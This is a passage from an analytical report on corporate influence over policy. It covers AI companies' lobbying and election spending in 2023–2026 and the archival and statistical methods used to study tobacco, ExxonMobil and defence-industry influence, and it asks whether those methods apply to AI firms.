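European companies instead argued, in the 2023 letter that Cédric O helped organise, that heavy rules would make Europe less competitive and leave it dependent on foreign technology. The argument about dependence suited Mistral, which could present itself as the alternative to American suppliers, better than it suited the American companies lobbying alongside it.

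In September 2022 OpenAI sent EU officials a document arguing that its model GPT-3 was not in itself a "high-risk" system, the category with the strictest duties in the AI Act. *Time* published the document the following June. The final act did not place general-purpose models in that category, but it created separate duties for them that went further than OpenAI had asked, including safety testing and incident reporting for the most powerful models. Together with the exemption for openly released models, this suggests that companies influenced details of the act but lost the argument over whether to have binding rules.

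The competitiveness argument was more successful after the AI Act became law. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report to the European Commission that listed complex technology rules among the causes of Europe's slow growth. In February 2025 the Commission announced that it would withdraw a proposed directive on liability for harm done by AI. That July, more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked it to "stop the clock" on the act for two years. A Commission spokesman said there would be no pause, but in November the Commission proposed delaying the rules for many high-risk systems by up to 16 months, as part of a package it described as simplification.

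The Commission first refused, then gave way after companies kept pressing. This sequence supports the companies' critics, but Draghi's report weakens their reading because a respected official had made the case ten months before the companies' letter. The bodies writing the technical standards that companies would use to comply had also fallen behind schedule, and enforcing the rules without standards would have been difficult regardless of anyone's views on growth. The Trump administration was attacking European technology rules at the same time, and Vice-President JD Vance criticised them in Paris in February 2025.

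The main delay did not apply to the duties on general-purpose models, so the American laboratories that had lobbied hardest against the original act gained relatively little from the delay. Companies that use AI in areas such as hiring and credit benefited most. On this evidence, the competitiveness narrative influenced European policy more than the narrative of a race with China influenced American legislators. But European officials helped create the competitiveness narrative, so the companies' contribution could be fairly small.

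### Election money in 2026

Companies and investors can also try to change who makes policy by spending on elections. Much of the money goes through super PACs, American political committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums but may not coordinate with candidates. Two networks dominated AI-related spending in the 2026 midterm elections. One of them, Leading the Future, started in August 2025 and advocates light regulation and a single set of national rules. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, the founders of Andreessen Horowitz, gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, were also among its largest donors.

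Public First started later to oppose it, and Amodei gave $1 million. In February, Anthropic gave $20 million to a related non-profit, Public First Action, which opposes federal attempts to block state laws without adequate safeguards (WYSU, 2026). *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that Anthropic stipulated that its money could not be spent on elections.

News reports often combine AI and cryptocurrency political spending because the AI groups copied the methods of Fairshake, a crypto super PAC. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, put the combined total at $250 million, including $170 million from crypto. The remaining $80 million is close to White's separate count of $79 million in AI money across 68 House and Senate seats, which Stan (2026) cited in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*.

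The two AI networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries. By Sledge's count, $21.3 million of that, or 42%, went to supporting or opposing Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had co-written the RAISE Act, a safety law for frontier models. Bores was seeking the Democratic nomination in New York's 12th congressional district. Stan's figures for the race add up to about $23 million, with just over $8 million from Leading the Future against Bores and about $15 million from Public First for him, so the exact total is uncertain.

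Bores lost in June, but his defeat is weak evidence that the industry punished a legislator for regulating it. His side outspent the other by nearly two to one, and the winner, Micah Lasher, also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future did not celebrate the result, which one safety advocate quoted by Axios took as an admission that it had not caused it. Some of the advertising against Bores attacked his former employer, Palantir, for its work with immigration authorities, which did not test whether voters accept the claim that regulation helps China.

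Fortune (2026) surveyed 35 elections that month and concluded that AI companies were getting very little for their money. Afterwards the networks became more cautious. Sledge found that just 5% of their direct spending went to contested races in the general election. Leading the Future put about $10 million into the autumn campaign, mostly into safe seats. The largest exception was $4.8 million for Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina, whose Democratic opponent, Annie Andrews, nicknamed her "Data Center Darline". Andrews won, and on the same night voters rejected AI data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures. Altman had already said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

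The networks can still claim that most of their candidates won, because they backed so many who were going to win anyway. White uses the crypto figures to show how misleading this can be. Fairshake's candidates won 86 of 93 races (92%), including all 74 in which they were clear or likely favourites, but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones (56%). The AI groups had the same pattern of easy victories and costly defeats.

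So far there is no good evidence that AI election money has changed a law, but the election results do not prove that the money was useless. Most Republicans whom either AI network supported in the closest races lost, but Republicans did badly in general, and Chow (2026) reports in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that Democrats won control of Congress. Some of the losers might have done worse without the spending. A super PAC can also change policy without winning a race if legislators avoid a subject for fear of becoming its next target, though the bills they never introduce are almost impossible to count. The visible evidence is against such an effect, since Bores's opponent and Fiefia both campaigned for AI rules.

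### Does the race narrative persuade the public?

An experiment could isolate the effect of the narrative. Researchers would randomly assign people to read either an argument for an AI policy or the same argument with the race against China added, then compare the two groups' answers. Because the assignment is random, any difference larger than chance would explain must come from the added words.

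Few researchers have tested the effects of these narratives. In June 2018 Baobao Zhang and Allan Dafoe surveyed 2,000 Americans and randomly showed some of them one of three messages: a nationalist message about the contest with China, a warning about the risks of an arms race, or an appeal to common humanity. They then asked whether the United States should invest more in military AI and whether it should cooperate with China. They concluded that anyone who wants to communicate the dangers of an arms race has to explain the trade-offs between such policies. The survey came four years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to how people respond to the narrative now.

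The size of such a study limits what it can find. For a yes-or-no question on which opinion is evenly divided, the smallest difference that a comparison of two groups will detect four times out of five is roughly:

d ≈ 2 / √n

where *n* is the number of people in each group. Four groups of 500 can reliably detect a difference of about nine percentage points. To detect a shift of five points, which would still matter in politics, researchers need about 1,600 people in each group. A small experiment that finds nothing therefore leaves room for a real but modest effect.

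Ordinary polls are a weaker substitute because they measure people's opinions but not what caused them. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on AI risk, released a poll of Republican voters the day after Trump cancelled the signing. Kahn reports that 79% wanted the government to test AI models before release and 87% wanted it to have the power to block models that threaten national security. Both questions invite agreement, and neither included a trade-off, as Kahn describes them.

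In a Gallup survey of 3,128 adults in spring 2025, 80% wanted the government to keep rules on AI safety and data security even if that slowed development, while 9% preferred the fastest possible development with fewer rules. The result is more believable because Gallup's partner in the survey, Eric Schmidt's Special Competitive Studies Project, had no obvious reason to want it. The question did not mention China, though, and mentioning it might have changed some answers.

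Even a large experiment on the public would miss the people who made most of these decisions. Trump cancelled the May signing after talking to a handful of advisers and executives. Large majorities of voters favoured testing, but they had no part in those conversations. To measure the narrative's effect on policy, researchers would need to run the same experiment on legislators, their staff and officials, who are much harder to recruit.

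## How did researchers expose influence by the tobacco, oil and defence industries?

Researchers studied the influence of the tobacco, oil and defence industries through records that companies and governments had left behind, such as letters, advertisements, tax returns and old intelligence estimates. They relied on these records because they could not rerun a vote in Congress without the lobbyists to see how it would have gone. They learned most when they could compare different kinds of records, such as a company's internal reports and its newspaper advertisements.

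### The tobacco papers

In 1994 an anonymous source sent several thousand pages from Brown & Williamson, an American cigarette maker, to a researcher in San Francisco. *Looking through a keyhole at the tobacco industry* (1995) introduced the first studies of these papers. The studies also used papers from Congress and from a former officer of British American Tobacco, Brown & Williamson's parent company. In 1998 the big American cigarette companies agreed to release millions more pages as part of a settlement of lawsuits by 46 states. The UCSF Industry Documents Library now holds 14 million tobacco documents.

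The most famous tobacco industry document is a 1969 proposal for cigarette advertisements. It contains the line "Doubt is our product" and describes doubt as the best way to compete with the "body of fact" in the public's mind. SourceWatch's wiki page *Smoking and Health Proposal* guesses that Brown & Williamson's marketing staff wrote it. The company later designed Kool advertisements with text about smoking and disease and tested them on focus groups. Kenyon (2016) dates the proposal's release to 1979, long before the lawsuits opened most of the industry's files.

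The memo is good evidence that the company planned to create a controversy. People often quote it as proof that the industry knew smoking killed people, but its writers didn't sound as though they accepted the science. They hoped to "put across the real facts about smoking and health", and a list of aims filed beside the memo called the link with lung cancer a "false conviction". They may have believed this, or written what their managers wanted to read.

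Other documents are better evidence of what companies privately knew. In 1963 Addison Yeaman, Brown & Williamson's general counsel, wrote that "nicotine is addictive" and that the company was in the business of selling an addictive drug. In 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies, including Brown & Williamson, told Congress under oath that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. Yeaman's memo is hard to dismiss because he was a senior officer writing against the company's interest, but it doesn't prove what a different executive believed 31 years later.

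The files also revealed how companies worked together. Bero's *Tobacco industry manipulation of research* quotes the notes of a 1988 meeting of British tobacco companies about second-hand smoke. Philip Morris proposed setting up teams of scientists around the world, organised partly by American lawyers, to "keep the controversy alive". The companies' law firms also chose and paid for research. Some of these projects examined whether genes, stress or low-protein diets could explain diseases that others blamed on smoking.

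A study of stress and illness may be sound, but its readers could not have guessed why a law firm had paid for it. In 1981 the Japanese scientist Takeshi Hirayama reported that the non-smoking wives of heavy smokers had up to twice the usual risk of lung cancer. In *How the tobacco industry responded to an influential study*, Hong and Bero used the industry's files to document its attempts to produce a credible rival study.

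Lawyers kept some of the most damaging material out of the archive. In 1986 a Brown & Williamson lawyer advised that its parent company should stop producing information abroad that could help people suing the company. The archive is also so large, at 14 million documents, that a researcher can find a memo to support almost any accusation, and a memo may record only a junior employee's bad idea that the company never pursued. Researchers therefore need to establish who received a memo and whether the company acted on it, as it did with the Kool advertisements.

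Bero adds that most industries have never had to disclose their files. Tobacco may look uniquely deceitful partly because the courts made its files public.

### What Exxon knew and what it advertised

In 2015 journalists published internal memos showing that Exxon scientists had discussed global warming since the late 1970s. ExxonMobil replied that the journalists had picked misleading extracts, and told the public, "Read all of these documents and make up your own mind." In response, Supran and Oreskes (2017) examined the documents in *Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)*.

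They gathered 187 documents, including 36 "advertorials", paid advertisements in the style of opinion pieces, from *The New York Times*. For each document they recorded whether it accepted or doubted that climate change was real and human-caused. One of them coded every document, and both independently coded a random 36 to check that the rules gave consistent results. They agreed 93% of the time. Since two people would sometimes agree by luck, they also calculated Krippendorff's alpha:

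α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

Their α was 0.84. With 7% observed disagreement, that implies that chance alone would have produced about 44%.

| Kind of document | Number | Took a position | Of those, accepted human-caused warming |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Internal papers | 32 | 20 | 80% |
| Peer-reviewed publications | 72 | 47 | 83% |
| Other publications | 47 | 35 | 66% |
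| Advertorials | 36 | 26 | 12% |

Of the advertorials that took a position, 81% expressed doubt. In one from 1997, Mobil called climate science too uncertain to justify "a plan of action that could plunge economies into turmoil".

The figure for internal papers depends heavily on how early doubts are counted. Most of those papers date from before 1990, when even careful scientists had doubts. Supran and Oreskes therefore did not count doubts that warming was happening if a document dated from 1990 or earlier, or doubts about the human cause if it dated from 1995 or earlier, the years when the UN's climate panel reached each conclusion. Without this allowance, only 17% of the internal papers accept human-caused warming outright, and 61% both accept and doubt it. The contrast with the advertorials is then weaker but still present, because the company's scientists told managers about both the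 warnings and the uncertainties, while the public heard mostly about the uncertainties.

The contrast between the internal papers and the advertorials is also partly a contrast between two firms, because Exxon and Mobil were separate companies until 1999. The internal papers are mostly Exxon's, while Mobil placed the advertorials of the 1990s. But Mobil had helped write a 1995 primer for the Global Climate Coalition, an industry lobby group, that rejected the arguments of climate contrarians as unconvincing. Two years later, Mobil was running advertisements that cast doubt on climate change. *Reply to Comment on 'Assessing ExxonMobil's climate change communications (1977–2014)'* (2020) defended the study after an ExxonMobil executive criticised it in the same journal. The two researchers reported in an addendum the same year that further documents strengthened their conclusion.

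*Assessing ExxonMobil's global warming projections* (Supran, Rahmstorf and Oreskes, 2023) compared 16 of the company's temperature forecasts with the warming that followed. The forecasts came from seven internal memos and five journal papers dated from 1977 to 2003, and averaged 0.20°C of warming per decade. Ten of the 16 matched observations within the margin of error, and 12 did once the researchers allowed for errors in predicting greenhouse gas levels.

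They also gave each forecast a skill score, which can be written as:

skill = 1 − (typical error of the forecast / typical error of predicting no change)

A forecast's skill is the percentage by which its error is smaller than the error from forecasting no warming. If the world warmed by 0.20°C per decade, a forecast of 0.25°C would have a skill of 75%, because its error would be a quarter as large. ExxonMobil's forecasts averaged 67%, while those that the climate scientist James Hansen presented to Congress in 1988 scored between 38% and 66%. Yet in 2000 Lee Raymond, ExxonMobil's chief executive, wrote that the science was not good enough "to make reasonable predictions".

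A high score shows that the company had access to good science, but not how much confidence executives placed in the forecasts, since nobody in 1982 knew which ones would turn out to be right. Four of the 16 forecasts came from outside models that Exxon's scientists had only passed on, and most of the rest were joint work with academics. Five of the 12 documents were public, so the findings were not secret. Two of the three researchers disclosed that they had given expert advice in climate lawsuits. This matters less than it would in a study that relied on judgement, because anyone can check their arithmetic against the temperature record.

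### Does the money predict the conclusion?

By the 1990s scientists had published dozens of reviews of the research on second-hand smoke, and the reviews reached conflicting conclusions. Barnes and Bero (1998), in *Why Review Articles on the Health-Effects of Passive Smoking Reach Different Conclusions*, collected 106 reviews from 1980 to 1995. Two assessors graded their quality without knowing who had written them or what the study was testing. One of the researchers separately recorded whether any author had taken tobacco money or joined industry-sponsored activities.

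Of the 31 reviews by authors with industry ties, 29 concluded that second-hand smoke was harmless. Of the other 75, only 10 did. The usual way to compare such groups is an odds ratio:

odds ratio = (29 / 2) / (10 / 65) ≈ 94

After Barnes and Bero adjusted for each review's quality, subject, year and peer-review status, the odds ratio was 88.4. No other factor they tested predicted the conclusion. Reviews by authors with industry ties were about seven times as likely as other reviews to dismiss the danger (94% against 13%). The odds ratio is much larger than seven because odds ratios become enormous when one group is nearly unanimous. The 88.4 estimate is imprecise, mainly because only two reviews by authors with industry ties found harm. If two more had done so, the unadjusted odds ratio would have fallen from 94 to 44. The 95% confidence interval runs from 16.4 to 476.5, and even 16.4 is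 a very large effect.

The result doesn't show whether the industry changed the authors' minds or looked for scientists who already doubted the danger, as in the earlier example of a company that funds 30 researchers out of 100. The two are about equally bad for a health official trying to decide what to believe. It is more worrying that quality did not explain the difference, because a reader could not have spotted the misleading reviews by looking for careless work.

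Farrell (2015), in *Network structure and influence of the climate change counter-movement*, applied a similar idea to 164 American organisations that disputed climate science. Tax records identified which of them had taken money from ExxonMobil or the Koch family's foundations, which drew on an industrial fortune based partly on oil. Farrell mapped the organisations' shared board members and other ties, then collected everything they had written on climate change from 1993 to 2013, about 40,000 texts, and compared it with news stories, presidential statements and speeches in Congress. A program turned each text into a list of numbers based on the words in it, and measured how alike two lists were:

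cos(A, B) = A·B / (‖A‖ ‖B‖)

The score is 0 for texts with no words in common and 1 for texts that use the same words in the same proportions. Organisations with money from either source sat closer to the centre of the network, and their writing was more similar to news coverage. The difference in similarity was about 0.03, when the average was between 0.15 and 0.25. Among organisations that received money, the amount made no difference. Similarity to news stories and presidential statements rose over the period, but similarity to speeches in Congress did not.

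In a companion paper, *Corporate funding and ideological polarization about climate change* (2015), Farrell found that funded organisations also wrote more about certain subjects, such as natural climate cycles and the benefits of carbon dioxide.

This method cannot tell agreement from disagreement. The program removed common English words before comparing texts, and standard lists of such words include "not". A think tank that wrote that the science was uncertain and a newspaper that wrote that it was not uncertain could get a perfect similarity score. ExxonMobil may also have given money to groups that were already good at getting into the news. A later study, *Computer-assisted classification of contrarian claims about climate change*, avoided the first problem by training software to recognise specific claims. But it had only 14 observations for linking those claims to funding, too few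 to settle much.

The defence industry's influence is even harder to show. Researchers can grade reviews of second-hand smoke because the answer is now known, but there is no correct answer against which to check a report recommending arms sales. In 2023 Ben Freeman of the Quincy Institute counted which think tanks three leading American newspapers had cited on military aid to Ukraine, and found that 85% of the mentions went to think tanks that took money from the defence industry. But most leading foreign-policy think tanks take such money, so a reporter who chose among them at random would also have cited funded ones most of the time. The Quincy Institute also had its own position on the war.

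Interviews show more directly how funding works. In "No such thing as a free donation?" (2022), Kjølv Egeland and Benoît Pelopidas examined the finances of 45 think tanks that work on nuclear weapons and interviewed analysts and grant managers. The interviewees described occasional direct censorship and a good deal of self-censorship, and said funders tended to support people whose views already suited them. People with a grievance may be more willing to give such interviews, and few would agree to be named.

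Leaked correspondence can fill some of the gap. In 2016 *The New York Times* used internal emails and memos to show how the Center for Strategic and International Studies had worked on a report about drones. The centre held private meetings with drone makers and their lobbyists, including one with an agenda item on "political obstacles to export". Its report recommended easing limits on drone exports, and its staff then argued for this to officials and congressional aides. The centre defended its work as independent. Washington eased the limits in 2015, though the manufacturers had also lobbied for this directly.

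### Sorting arguments from tactics

By 2016 researchers had published more than 800 papers based on the tobacco archive, most of them about a single campaign or country. To build a more general account, Ulucanlar, Fooks and Gilmore (2016), in *The Policy Dystopia Model*, reviewed 65 papers on how the industry had fought taxes and marketing restrictions. They labelled each piece of evidence as an argument or a technique, then grouped the labels to find patterns.

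The model is named after the industry's story that any proposed rule will lead to a miserable future. Companies exaggerate the costs by warning of lost jobs, smuggling, expensive lawsuits and a "nanny state", and they deny the benefits by calling the evidence weak or the policy unnecessary. They say little about their own lost profits. They also warn that the wrong people will gain, such as smugglers or rich insurance companies.

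To give that story more weight, companies recruit allies, commission favourable research, hide their role in it, seek access to officials and go to court. Philip Morris wrote in a 1989 document that "sometimes we will need to speak as independent scientists" and sometimes as the smoker. Ulucanlar and colleagues found more than 50 alliances with groups that had no commercial interest in tobacco, from trade unions to women's organisations, and at least 15 front groups or fake grassroots campaigns.

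Arguments and tactics can reinforce each other. R.J. Reynolds created a group to campaign against cigarette smuggling. It also created a company, Northern Brands International, that kept its own smuggling networks in Canada running. The industry then cited the smuggling to get a tax rise reversed.

The model also lists what companies try to achieve. They prefer to defeat a policy outright. If they can't, they try to delay it, weaken it, prevent later rules (for instance by getting a state to override stricter local laws), overturn it, or find a way round it. In 1994 British American Tobacco persuaded Uzbekistan to replace a planned law with a voluntary advertising code. When researchers have both a company's letters and the drafts of a law, they can sometimes trace a change in the drafts to a request from the company. This is the closest any of these methods comes to showing an effect on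 policy.

The source papers have limits, some of which Ulucanlar and colleagues acknowledge. Three-quarters of the papers concern North America, Europe or Australasia, and some describe events from the 1970s. The tables count how many papers mention each tactic, which depends partly on what researchers found interesting. The model also cannot show whether an argument is wrong. Cigarette taxes do take a larger share of poor people's incomes, and a shopkeeper who has never heard from a tobacco company might object to them for that reason. Tactics such as using front groups are therefore better evidence of improper influence than the arguments are, because a shopkeeper with a sincere objection would not need them.

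Researchers have since used the model without leaked documents. *Looking back and planning ahead* applies it to the arguments for repealing New Zealand's plans to phase out smoking. *Industry responses to unhealthy food retail promotion restrictions* applies it to what food companies told the Scottish government about limits on promoting unhealthy food. Both studies identified the arguments, but the Scottish one used only public material, which seldom reveals hidden tactics.

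InfluenceMap, a London research group, does something similar for climate policy and turns the result into a score. Its analysts list policy questions, such as carbon taxes and emissions standards, and the places where a company might state a view, such as its website, its letters to regulators and its executives' speeches. They rate each piece of evidence from −2 (strongly opposed) to +2 (strongly in favour). In simplified form:

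score = 100 × (weighted average rating + 2) / 4

If a company supports carbon taxes on its website (+1) but opposes an actual carbon tax in a letter to a regulator (−2), and the letter counts double, its average is −1 and its score is 25 out of 100. InfluenceMap also counts the positions of a company's trade associations, so a firm cannot keep a good score by leaving the opposition to an association. It has rated hundreds of companies, and by early 2023 it ranked ExxonMobil among the most negative, with lobbying that on balance opposed the goals of the Paris climate agreement.

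The scores depend on the policies and weights chosen by InfluenceMap, which campaigns for stronger climate policy. Analysts can only rate the evidence they can see, so a company that lobbies by phone without leaving a written record may score better than it should. The scores also measure what a company wants from policy, so a company with an F may not have influenced policy at all.

### Checking old threat estimates

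Governments sometimes make predictions about an enemy's weapons that are precise enough to check decades later. Checking them is the most direct test of threat inflation, and the best ones to check are the American estimates of Soviet strength during the cold war.

In December 1957, two months after the Soviet Union launched the satellite Sputnik, American intelligence agencies predicted that it could have 100 intercontinental missiles a year after it fielded its first few, and 500 within two or three years. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in the 1960 presidential campaign. By September 1961, after studying satellite photographs, the agencies had cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers. The true number was probably four, far fewer than the United States had.

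Senator Stuart Symington, one of the most vocal politicians on the missile gap, got alarming figures from Thomas Lanphier, a former aide who had become a vice-president of Convair, the company that built the Atlas missile. But the classified estimates were already too high before Lanphier got involved. The Air Force, which would operate most of the new missiles, consistently gave higher figures than the Army and Navy, which competed with it for money. President Eisenhower had spy-plane photographs that cast doubt on the gap, but would not reveal them. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning out missiles like sausages. A researcher who looked only at company files would have missed most of this explanation.

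Companies had even less to do with the Team B exercise of 1976. Conservative critics thought the CIA was underestimating the Soviet Union, and a board of outside advisers to the president asked for a competing assessment. CIA director William Colby refused, but his successor, George H. W. Bush, agreed while Ronald Reagan was attacking the administration as soft on Moscow in the Republican primaries. The best-known outside panel, led by the Harvard historian Richard Pipes, concluded that the Soviet Union was seeking superiority and was prepared to fight a nuclear war.

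Team B predicted that the Soviets would have about 500 Backfire bombers by early 1984, but they had 235. The panel also suggested that the Soviets might have deployed a new way of detecting American submarines without sound, even though it had found no evidence of one. This resembles the circular reasoning that Kaufmann lists as a sign of threat inflation.

Pipes had a partial defence, because war plans that emerged after 1989 showed that the Warsaw Pact had expected to use nuclear weapons early in a European war. This supports the panel's view of Soviet doctrine, though not its numbers. The CIA's own analysts were not a reliable standard either. An internal CIA review in 1989 found that the agency had also overestimated, year after year, how fast Soviet forces would modernise.

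Team B's effect is hard to judge. Someone leaked its conclusions to the press within weeks, several members helped found a group that campaigned for larger military budgets, and some later worked for Reagan. But spending rose fastest after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in 1979, which would have increased it even without Team B.

Checking forecasts can also mislead if researchers pick only the memorable errors. People remember the missile gap because the estimate was so wrong, and in the direction that critics of the military expected. The CIA erred the other way in 1949, when it thought the Soviets would most probably test an atomic bomb in 1953. They tested one in August 1949. A fair audit would collect every estimate from a period and check whether the errors mostly went in one direction. Even then, it would not show why, since an analyst who sincerely fears missing a threat will also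 overestimate it.

### Counting former officials

In a 2008 report, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the US government for Congress, counted former Pentagon staff working for defence contractors. It matched Pentagon personnel files with tax records, so it did not have to rely on companies or former officials to report the moves. In 2006, 52 contractors employed about 86,000 people who had left the Pentagon since 2001. Of these, 2,435 had been generals, admirals, senior civilians or officials who managed or awarded contracts.

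The GAO also estimated how many of the former officials might have a conflict of interest. At least 422 could have worked on contracts connected to their old agencies, and at least nine on the same contracts they had overseen in government. In 2021 it reported that 14 large contractors had employed about 1,700 former senior and purchasing officials in 2019. This does not show a fall from the earlier total, because it covers far fewer companies.

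These counts are unusually reliable, but they don't show whether the hiring mattered. The law permits most such moves, and a company that builds submarines has good reason to hire people who have commanded them. The GAO also had no equivalent of the senators' departures that let Blanes i Vidal and colleagues estimate how much a lobbyist's connections were worth. To show an effect, researchers would have to compare the contracts of companies that hired an official with those of similar companies that did not, or find letters in which an official and a future employer discussed a pending decision.

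### What each method can establish

Researchers can use the methods together, and several did. The table gives what each can establish on its own.

| Method | Private knowledge | Coordination | Bias in research | Effect on policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Reading internal papers (tobacco archive) | Yes, for the people who wrote or received them | Yes | Yes, including why a company paid for a study | Sometimes, if the drafts of the law also survive |
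| Comparing private papers with advertisements (Supran and Oreskes) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Scoring a company's own forecasts (Supran and colleagues) | Partly: how good its science was, not what executives believed | No | No | No |
| Comparing conclusions by funding (Barnes and Bero) | No | No | Yes, but not whether money changed minds or chose them | No |
| Mapping funders, people and texts (Farrell) | No | Partly: shared people and donors | Partly: choice of subject | No: similar wording is only a hint |
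| Classifying arguments and tactics (Ulucanlar and colleagues) | Only through internal papers | Yes, where papers reveal the tactics | Partly | Sometimes, through individual cases |
| Scoring lobbying positions (InfluenceMap) | No | Partly: trade association ties | No | No |
| Checking threat estimates (missile gap, Team B) | Only if records show who doubted them | No | Yes, if the errors lean one way | No |
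| Counting former officials (GAO) | No | No: it shows opportunity | No | No |

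## Can influence by AI companies be detected with the same methods?

Methods that rely on public records work on AI companies with little change. Researchers can count the officials who join them, trace their donations and score the positions they take. The companies supply plenty of material, such as OpenAI's 15-page letter to the White House. But the most revealing work on tobacco and oil also needed internal documents or a settled scientific answer, and researchers have much less of either for AI companies.

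### Where the older methods fail

Lawsuits made the tobacco companies' internal files public, but no lawsuit has done this for AI companies on anything like that scale. Without such an archive, nobody can systematically compare what executives tell one another about China or catastrophe with what they tell officials.

The main dangers are also forecasts, whereas researchers could check Exxon's temperature predictions and the reviews of second-hand smoke because the answers are now known. If reports paid for by AI companies turned out to be gloomier than other reports, that would show a link between funding and pessimism, but not which reports were wrong. A few forecasts will become checkable. In Anthropic's bad scenario for 2028, for example, data centres with Huawei chips win customers around the world, and by the end of that year it will be clear whether they have.

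Disagreement between companies causes a different problem. Tobacco firms wanted much the same thing on second-hand smoke, so "industry money" was a meaningful category. Suppose a researcher collects 100 reports on chip exports, half funded by Nvidia and half by Anthropic. Of the Nvidia reports, 20% favour tighter controls, and of the Anthropic reports, 80% do. Half of the reports without company money favour them too. The researcher who pools the funded reports gets:

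odds ratio = (50 / 50) / (50 / 50) = 1

The separate odds ratios are 0.25 for Nvidia and 4 for Anthropic, which are both large, but combined they look like no effect. To avoid missing these effects, a researcher has to work out what each donor wants on each issue, which takes more judgement than recording whether a report had industry funding.

### What the AI studies have found

In an early attempt to map the problem, Kevin Wei and three colleagues published interviews with 17 AI policy specialists in 2024. Fifteen described agenda-setting, in which companies influence which issues officials take up, 13 described advocacy such as lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. Interviews like these are a good guide to where to look, but they can't show that agenda-setting matters more than lobbying, since experts in a small field hear the same stories.

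Birhane and colleagues then counted cases of capture. Seven experts met weekly for ten months to discuss news stories and listed 27 mechanisms, ranging from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", in which a company poses as a guardian of safety while doing little to ensure it. Two team members independently read each of 100 articles, and after comparing notes the team recorded 249 instances of these mechanisms. The argument that regulation stifles innovation appeared in 16 of the articles, and complaints about red tape in 15.

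The coders often disagreed before they compared notes. Of 100 articles, they chose identical mechanisms for 21, shared at least one for another 44, and had none in common for 35. If each coder had picked two of the 27 labels at random, they would have shared at least one for about 15% of articles, far below the actual 65%. Supran and Oreskes agreed on 93% of their documents, but they had only a few possible answers to choose from.

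One disagreement was over an article about a partnership between Mistral and Helsing, a German defence start-up. One coder labelled it economic coercion of a government and the other did not. The team decided that the label should cover only explicit threats, and removed it from the article. This was sensible, but another pair of coders might have decided differently. Even the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight*, a summary by one of the researchers' institutions, defines "narrative capture" in words that the paper uses for direct influence on policy.

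The choice of articles mattered even more. The researchers took 25 from a collection that experts had compiled on regulation and capture, and 75 from a systematic search of Reuters. Lobbying appeared in 40% of the experts' articles but only 3% of the Reuters ones, and the revolving door in 24% and 5%. Neither sample shows how common lobbying is, because the experts were looking for it, while a news agency mostly reports what is announced, which rarely includes lobbyists' meetings.

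Birhane and colleagues say their results cannot show whether the mechanisms changed any regulation. One of their labels, "government adopting industry framing", would also apply to an official who held the view before any company expressed it.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied what companies told legislators directly in six hearings on AI that a Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Leach found three ideas that industry witnesses voiced and senators repeated: that AI will bring vast benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies are building it in line with American values.

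Some of the examples are quite consistent with influence. At the first hearing, Sam Altman said that AI might one day help cure cancer but that OpenAI's systems could not do so yet. At the second, the subcommittee's chairman, Richard Blumenthal, listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without repeating Altman's qualification.

Another example points the other way. Leach quotes William Dally of Nvidia saying that the AI genie was already out of the bottle, and notes that Senator Cory Booker used the same metaphor. But Booker used it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have learnt it from Dally. Both could have picked it up almost anywhere.

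Leach did the coding alone, so there is no rate of agreement between coders. Leach writes that ten of sixteen participants represented industry but elsewhere says that 21 people testified, which would lower industry's share from 63% to 48%. The ten seem to include Gary Marcus and Yoshua Bengio, professors whom Leach labels as belonging to both academia and industry. Bengio had signed a 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause in training the most powerful models, which is not a typical industry request.

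Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues (2026), in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation*, tested a more specific fear, that companies dominate rule-making by supplying more technical material than anyone else can. Scholars call this "information capture". US federal agencies usually invite written comments from the public when they plan a rule or want advice. The researchers collected 2,664 substantial comments on 40 such requests about AI and used software to extract every source the commenters cited.

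In comments of equal length, universities, government bodies, civil society groups and trade associations cited 1.7 to 2.4 times as many sources as businesses did. Universities cited research papers about eight times as often as businesses. Tran and colleagues expected companies to cite their own work more than others did, because food companies had done so in public health consultations, but they found no reliable difference. 38 commenters, from several kinds of organisation, made 55% of all self-citations.

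The study found little support for the idea that comments alone are a means of information capture. That conclusion is reasonable, but counting citations is an imperfect way to measure information. A company can describe its own unpublished test results without citing anything, and an official may find that more useful than twenty references. Trade associations cited far more legal and government sources than individual companies did, so studying only the companies would miss part of what industry sends to regulators.

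The researchers also had no outcome to measure, because many of the requests never led to a rule. Treating an agency's acknowledgement of a comment as an outcome would be risky. A study by Alexander Love, which they cite, found that in 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023, about two-thirds of the agencies' references to public comments came without any change to the binding text. Agencies may mention comments mainly to protect themselves in court.

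### Anthropic's confidential bill

On 16 October 2026 *Politico* published a draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress in confidence. This allowed a small version of the comparison Supran and Oreskes made between Exxon's papers and Mobil's advertisements.

Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic wants governments to have the power to block dangerous AI deployments* that Anthropic publicly called in June for governments to have the power to block risky models. That month, Sunil (2026) reported in *Anthropic urges US to not block state AI regulations* that the company had also told Congress not to override state AI laws without a "rigorous" federal law on catastrophic risks.

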